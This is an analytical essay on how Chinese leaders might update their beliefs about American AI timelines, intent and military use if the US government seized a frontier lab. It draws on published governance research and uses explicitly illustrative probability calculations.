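Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, focuses on the size of the American lead, because a country that is far ahead has less need to race. Pooling Western computing power would speed up American development and could lengthen the lead. But bureaucracy and the loss of competition might slow the merged project, and China might centralize its own labs or try to slow American development, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson call the net effect on racing unclear, but their best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would probably speed up and try harder to steal model weights.

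China might speed up its AI development for two separate reasons. A project that merged several US labs would have more computing power, so China would face a stronger competitor even if it learned nothing about American plans. The merger might also convince Beijing that Washington expected AI to become decisive soon. If the US government seized only one lab and pooled no computing power, Beijing's response would depend more on what it inferred about Washington's expectations.

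Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect a national project to alarm other countries, which might see it as a Manhattan Project for AI. They think China might then join an arms race or threaten to sabotage American development. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide. They offer little evidence about China specifically, but their prediction is still plausible for a project that openly aims at military dominance. It is less certain for a takeover that officials explain only briefly.

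*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that Washington could not avoid the problem by keeping such a project secret. In its view, China could detect an American attempt to win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at nearly all mental work, from the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of its researchers. A lab with shareholders and thousands of employees would be even harder to seize quietly.

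Katzke and Futerman also point out that the case for racing assumes that rivals already understand what superintelligence would mean. If Chinese leaders understand this, a takeover would teach them little about why the technology matters. But much of the evidence suggests that they doubt AGI is near. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. They expect leaders without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A takeover would be less concrete evidence than a working model, but Chinese leaders would find it harder to dismiss than another speech. It could therefore turn China into the alert rival that supporters of a race assume it already is.

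An essay in the Cairo Review comes closest to addressing what Beijing would learn. It suggests that Beijing already assumes the US government and the frontier labs are closely tied, so Chinese officials may interpret an American executive's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons as a statement of government intent. The essay also lists conditions under which Beijing might nationalize a Chinese lab. Perhaps the most important is evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.

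These two points are consistent, though the essay does not connect them. An official who already thinks the labs belong to the American security apparatus would learn little from a takeover about who controls them. But the official would want to know why Washington had acted now, and a dangerous new model would be one obvious answer.

Role-playing games also provide some evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the side losing the race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The Chinese side found it easier to nationalize companies, while the American side found partnerships easier. But people playing Chinese leaders may not think like them, and the lessons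 come from the facilitators' reflections, so the games are weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

None of these works estimates how much a takeover would change each of Beijing's beliefs. Any such estimate has to be a reconstruction, and the numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### The military role of American AI

Beijing already knows that the US military uses frontier models in war. If Beijing is 95 per cent sure that Washington treats the labs as a military asset, and thinks a takeover is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false, a takeover would raise its confidence only to about 99 per cent.

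Raising Chinese leaders' confidence that the labs have a military role from 95 to 99 per cent would affect very few decisions. If this belief made them willing to spend more on military AI, they already had enough reason to do so. The change could matter for an act so dangerous that they would want near-certainty first, such as an attack on American data centres, because their doubt would fall from one in 20 to about one in 77. But even a leader certain of the labs' military role would have little reason to risk war unless American AI seemed close to being decisive. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but think one might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

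### Timelines

A takeover could change Beijing's beliefs about American timelines much more. Suppose again that Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that senior US officials expect decisive AI within two years. It also sees a 20 per cent chance of a takeover if they do and a 5 per cent chance if they don't. Before the takeover, the chance that officials have short timelines and seize a lab is 30 per cent of 20 per cent, or 6 per cent. The chance that they have longer timelines and seize one anyway is 70 per cent of 5 per cent, or 3.5 per cent. After a takeover, only those two possibilities remain, so the chance that officials have short timelines rises to 6 out of 9.5, or about 63 per cent.

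Beijing might start some responses, such as moving chips from scattered local data centres into one large state-run cluster, only if it thought short American timelines more likely than not. If its estimate rose from 30 to 63 per cent, it would go ahead with them.

A threshold of 50 per cent makes sense if responding needlessly would harm Beijing about as much as failing to respond when it should have. If failing to respond would be four times as harmful, Beijing should act on any probability above 20 per cent, and would have acted before the takeover. If responding needlessly would be four times as harmful, Beijing should wait until the probability reaches 80 per cent, and the takeover would not raise it that far. A takeover can therefore change Beijing's decision only if the threshold lies between its old estimate and its new one.

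### Domestic reasons for a takeover

The jump to 63 per cent depends on Beijing thinking that Washington would rarely seize a lab for reasons unrelated to decisive AI. But several American writers have proposed seizing labs for such reasons.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies might never make a profit but are too useful to let die. They propose running the research side like the national laboratories and the data centres like public utilities. They want to give up on AGI, which they call a fanciful goal, and concentrate on making AI useful to the public. Investors have not yet rejected Anthropic, whose shares rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. But if the market collapsed and Washington followed this plan, Beijing would have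 good reason to think American officials expected less from AI than before.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take AI companies from their owners without compensation, as a matter of popular sovereignty. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, although it no longer includes a power to requisition property. He wrote the piece partly because many readers, including a friend who follows the industry closely, had taken an earlier version for a call to bail the companies out. If Americans could mistake a call for confiscation for a bailout proposal, Chinese officials could easily misjudge the motive behind a real takeover.

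A takeover might also be cheaper than it looks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that two classes of share control Anthropic but carry no claim to its economic value. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and the other gives the founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it seizes, but the amount owed for these shares might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to go public. Porcaro admits that the approach is novel, shareholders would sue and courts might be sceptical.

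He calls the government's reason for acting "almost immaterial" to his argument. His examples include a nearly finished dangerous technology, a bioweapon made in the company's laboratory, a war and a renewed quarrel with the administration. The reason would matter a great deal to Beijing. A president who had to pay $1.4 trillion would need a strong motive, but one who could pay far less might act on a grudge or a passing worry. Beijing could therefore infer less from a cheaper seizure, although the government would still face lawsuits and might lose the lab's engineers.

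These writers do not hold office, and Ackerman, Schneier and Sanders want things the Trump administration probably does not. Their proposals show only that Americans can want a takeover for reasons unrelated to China. The president's hostility to Anthropic is a more immediate example of such a reason.

Suppose Beijing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeover because US officials might act for domestic reasons, whatever they expect from AI. The chance is now 30 per cent if officials have short timelines and 15 per cent if they don't. A takeover then raises the probability Beijing gives to short timelines to only 46 per cent, and Beijing does not build the cluster.

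| Belief | Before | Chance of a takeover if true | Chance if false | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treats the labs as a military asset | 95% | 10% | 2.5% | 99% |
| US officials expect decisive AI within two years | 30% | 20% | 5% | 63% |
| The same timelines belief, with domestic reasons added | 30% | 30% | 15% | 46% |

The estimate would stay below 50 per cent even if it rose by a little more than 6 points. Two Chinese analysts who disagreed only about American domestic politics could therefore recommend opposite policies after the same takeover.

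Domestic reasons for a takeover may also be less likely when officials have short timelines. If AI is a bubble, companies are more likely to fail and officials are less likely to expect decisive AI. Suppose domestic reasons add 5 percentage points to the chance of a takeover when officials have short timelines and 15 when they don't. A takeover would then raise Beijing's estimate that officials have short timelines from 30 to only about 35 per cent.

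### What officials may have seen

The numbers so far describe what American officials expect. Beijing would also have to decide whether those officials were right. The main reason to trust them is that they can test models before release, and The Cairo Review describes the government as becoming an early user of the models as well. If Washington seized a lab two weeks after testing its newest model, Beijing could guess that the tests had shown something remarkable, even without knowing what it was.

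No published work makes this argument outright, but it follows from what officials can see. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of decisive AI within two years if American officials expect it, and a 5 per cent chance if they don't. The difference between these figures reflects how much Beijing trusts the officials' private information. If Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that officials expect decisive AI, its own estimate is 11 per cent. If the takeover raises the 30 per cent to 63 per cent, Beijing's estimate rises to about 18 per cent. If Beijing also considers the domestic reasons for a takeover, its estimate rises to only about 14 per cent.

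Beijing could therefore become fairly sure that Washington was preparing for AI to provide a decisive advantage, while still thinking that Washington was probably wrong. Beijing might have to respond anyway, because that expectation may lead US officials to take risks or impose new controls.

If Beijing concluded from the Fable 5 order that American officials were easily frightened, the gap between 25 and 5 per cent would shrink, and Beijing would learn more from a takeover about how easily they took fright than about what evidence they had.

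Chinese spies might also have seen the evidence already. Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events in the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran. If Beijing had stolen the test results beforehand, the takeover would reveal only how seriously Washington took the model.

### Racing or restraint

Beijing's belief about American intent would be the hardest to update, because a government might seize a lab either to speed up AI development or to stop it. It could give the lab more chips and direct its research towards weapons, or it could cancel the next training run because it feared losing control of a model. Barnett and Scher note that a halt might be simpler after centralization, because officials would have fewer developers to coordinate, and that a national project could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. If Beijing thought a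 government with either aim was about equally likely to take over a lab, it would learn almost nothing about intent from a takeover.

Small changes in this belief could still matter. Katzke and Futerman think that two states considering a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does but would rather race than hold back alone. In their illustration, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. On these figures, Beijing should hold back if it thinks the chance that Washington will too is above about 11 per cent. A takeover that lowered Beijing's estimate of that chance from 15 to 10 per cent would make racing the better choice.

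The same figures also suggest that Washington would only need to convince Beijing that restraint was a real possibility, not that US intentions were good. This depends heavily on assuming that racing is very bad for both sides. A Chinese leader who thinks of AI as something like electricity would reject that assumption and might see little to lose by going faster.

If Washington seized a lab to slow it down, it would have to show Beijing that the lab had slowed down. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that if a government project pauses because of an imminent catastrophe, it should tell China, ideally with verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities, and start work on a treaty. That evidence would help explain the pause, but Beijing would also want proof that training had stopped.

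Outsiders could see some of this. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing project's energy use to give it away, and energy use might also reveal that a large data centre had gone idle. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even inspectors inside a data centre would find no physical traces showing which computations had run there. Washington could idle one building while training continued in another, or it could truthfully say that training had stopped while a building stayed busy answering customers' questions. She wants the government to develop better verification methods in advance, because agreements between rivals are hard to sustain without them.

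Without such methods, Beijing would have to judge intent from cruder evidence, such as who ran the lab and whether Washington tightened chip controls in the same month.

### The form of the takeover

A forced takeover would suggest that something had gone wrong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that Washington would want companies as active and willing partners in a national project. If officials compelled a lab anyway, Beijing could infer either that the lab had refused something important or that the officials thought they had no time to negotiate. Only the second would be evidence of short timelines. If Washington seized Anthropic, a refusal would be the more natural explanation, given the company's public refusal in 2026 and the injunction it won.

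What Beijing learned would also depend on how the government took control. If Congress bought a failing lab and put it under a civilian agency, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, Beijing could check the government's stated reason against the company's accounts and the debates in Congress. If the president seized Anthropic's controlling shares overnight, Beijing would have little public record to check. He would take charge of the company's decisions, but ordinary shareholders would still own nearly all of its economic value. The seizure would therefore neither save the company from bankruptcy nor claim its profits for the public, which points more towards an interest in what the lab was building.

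### Researchers who leave

By taking over the lab, Washington would risk losing the people who make it valuable, as in the scenario by jhallard. If many of them left, Beijing might expect the American lead to shrink soon and see less reason to hurry.

Beijing could also ask why officials had taken this risk. They might not have foreseen it, or they might have thought the researchers no longer mattered as much. According to jhallard, the labs are trying to automate as much of their research as they can, and the more they succeed, the more easily a government can control them by replacing a few executives. If Washington seized a lab, lost many of its researchers and still released better models on schedule, Beijing would have strong evidence that AI was doing much of the work. Many American researchers would see that as a sign that decisive AI was close.

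Beijing would have to wait several months for this evidence, but in the meantime it might learn something from people who left the lab. Jhallard notes that many frontier lab employees are in the US on visas or have dual citizenship, and that the government could require security clearances for some of the work. Some of those who lost their jobs as a result might go to China, where officials could ask them what they had been building.

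### How Washington treats the other labs

A government that expected decisive AI within two years would have a strong reason to concentrate chips and talent, and it might not need to seize the other labs to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could perhaps use the contested allocation authority in the Defense Production Act to control computing power, which could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the government's project.

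In the numerical example, Beijing puts the chance that US officials have short timelines at 46 per cent after a takeover, once it allows for domestic reasons. Suppose Washington then has a 60 per cent chance of redirecting the other labs' computing power if officials have short timelines, and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. If Washington redirects it, Beijing's estimate rises to 72 per cent. If Washington leaves the other labs alone, the estimate falls to 30 per cent, where it stood before the takeover.

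Washington's treatment of the other labs would help Beijing work out why it had taken one over. A president who had seized Anthropic out of dislike would probably give its rivals contracts, while one who thought any frontier model could escape human control would have to restrict all of them. Beijing would need time to be sure that Washington was leaving the other labs alone, since officials might be planning to deal with them later.

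### Less to learn afterwards

Beijing might learn something from the takeover itself but then find it harder to learn more. Private labs announce new models, publish test results and let customers worldwide try their products. Forethought adds that competition encourages them to publish safety research so that they look more responsible than their rivals. A lab that the government ran for national security would have less reason to share such information, since it would have fewer customers to attract and more to keep secret.

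Chinese analysts could try to learn from researchers' silence, as Flerov did in 1942. Barnett and Scher propose judging other countries' progress in a similar way, by tracking whether experts have disappeared from public view or stopped publishing. But Flerov learned something from the silence because no government had announced that it was classifying uranium research. After an announced takeover, Beijing would expect the lab's researchers to stop publishing whether they had made a major advance or been held up for six months by security paperwork.

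A takeover would mainly make Beijing's mistakes about the lab last longer. If Beijing overestimated the lab's progress, there would be no disappointing product to correct the error. If it underestimated the lab, it might not find out until the US military used the lab's work. If Washington seemed to expect decisive AI within two years, Beijing could still grow more doubtful after eighteen uneventful months, but that is a slow way to correct an estimate.

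Two things could limit the loss. The other labs would go on publishing if Washington left them alone, and because the frontier labs are similar in ability, their models would show roughly what the seized lab could do. A takeover might also make the lab more open. Schneier and Sanders want public ownership so that the most important models can be open and transparent, and if Washington ran a lab that way, Chinese engineers might learn more about it than they do now. Such openness is likely if nationalization follows a market collapse but very unlikely if the Pentagon takes charge.

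### Reasons to react without learning anything

Beijing might respond to a takeover even if none of its beliefs changed. The most urgent reason would be espionage. Hadshar and Davidson expect a centralized project to have better security eventually, but also to attract more serious and possibly earlier attacks, before its defences are ready. Seizing a single lab would create a similar incentive to attack early. Chinese spies who had only been watching the lab might try to steal its models at once, because theft would become much harder after American agencies had rebuilt its security.

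A takeover would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to react. The Cairo Review argues that when Washington can change or delay access to American models, foreign governments and businesses have more reason to use Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off. A takeover would strengthen that argument, and Beijing could make it abroad without changing its opinion of American intentions.

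Officials who already wanted tighter control over Chinese labs could cite Washington's example, much as Chinese scientists used Reagan's missile defence plan to win support for the 863 Program. They would need to persuade their leaders only that the Americans had settled who was in charge and that China should do the same, not that AGI was near. The Cairo Review doubts that Beijing would begin by expropriating a company, because doing so could drive away researchers and slow the lab down. It expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access, controls on computing power and a larger Party presence inside the firms. Beijing can already do most of this, so a sudden tightening might result more from some officials using the opportunity than from a new fear of the United States.

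American analysts would have trouble telling the difference. Many already regard the Chinese state's influence over its labs as effectively nationalization, and The Cairo Review warns that each government tends to see the other's growing control as proof of militarization. If Beijing tightened control over its labs a month after an American takeover, officials in Washington who had been unsure whether China was racing could conclude that it was.
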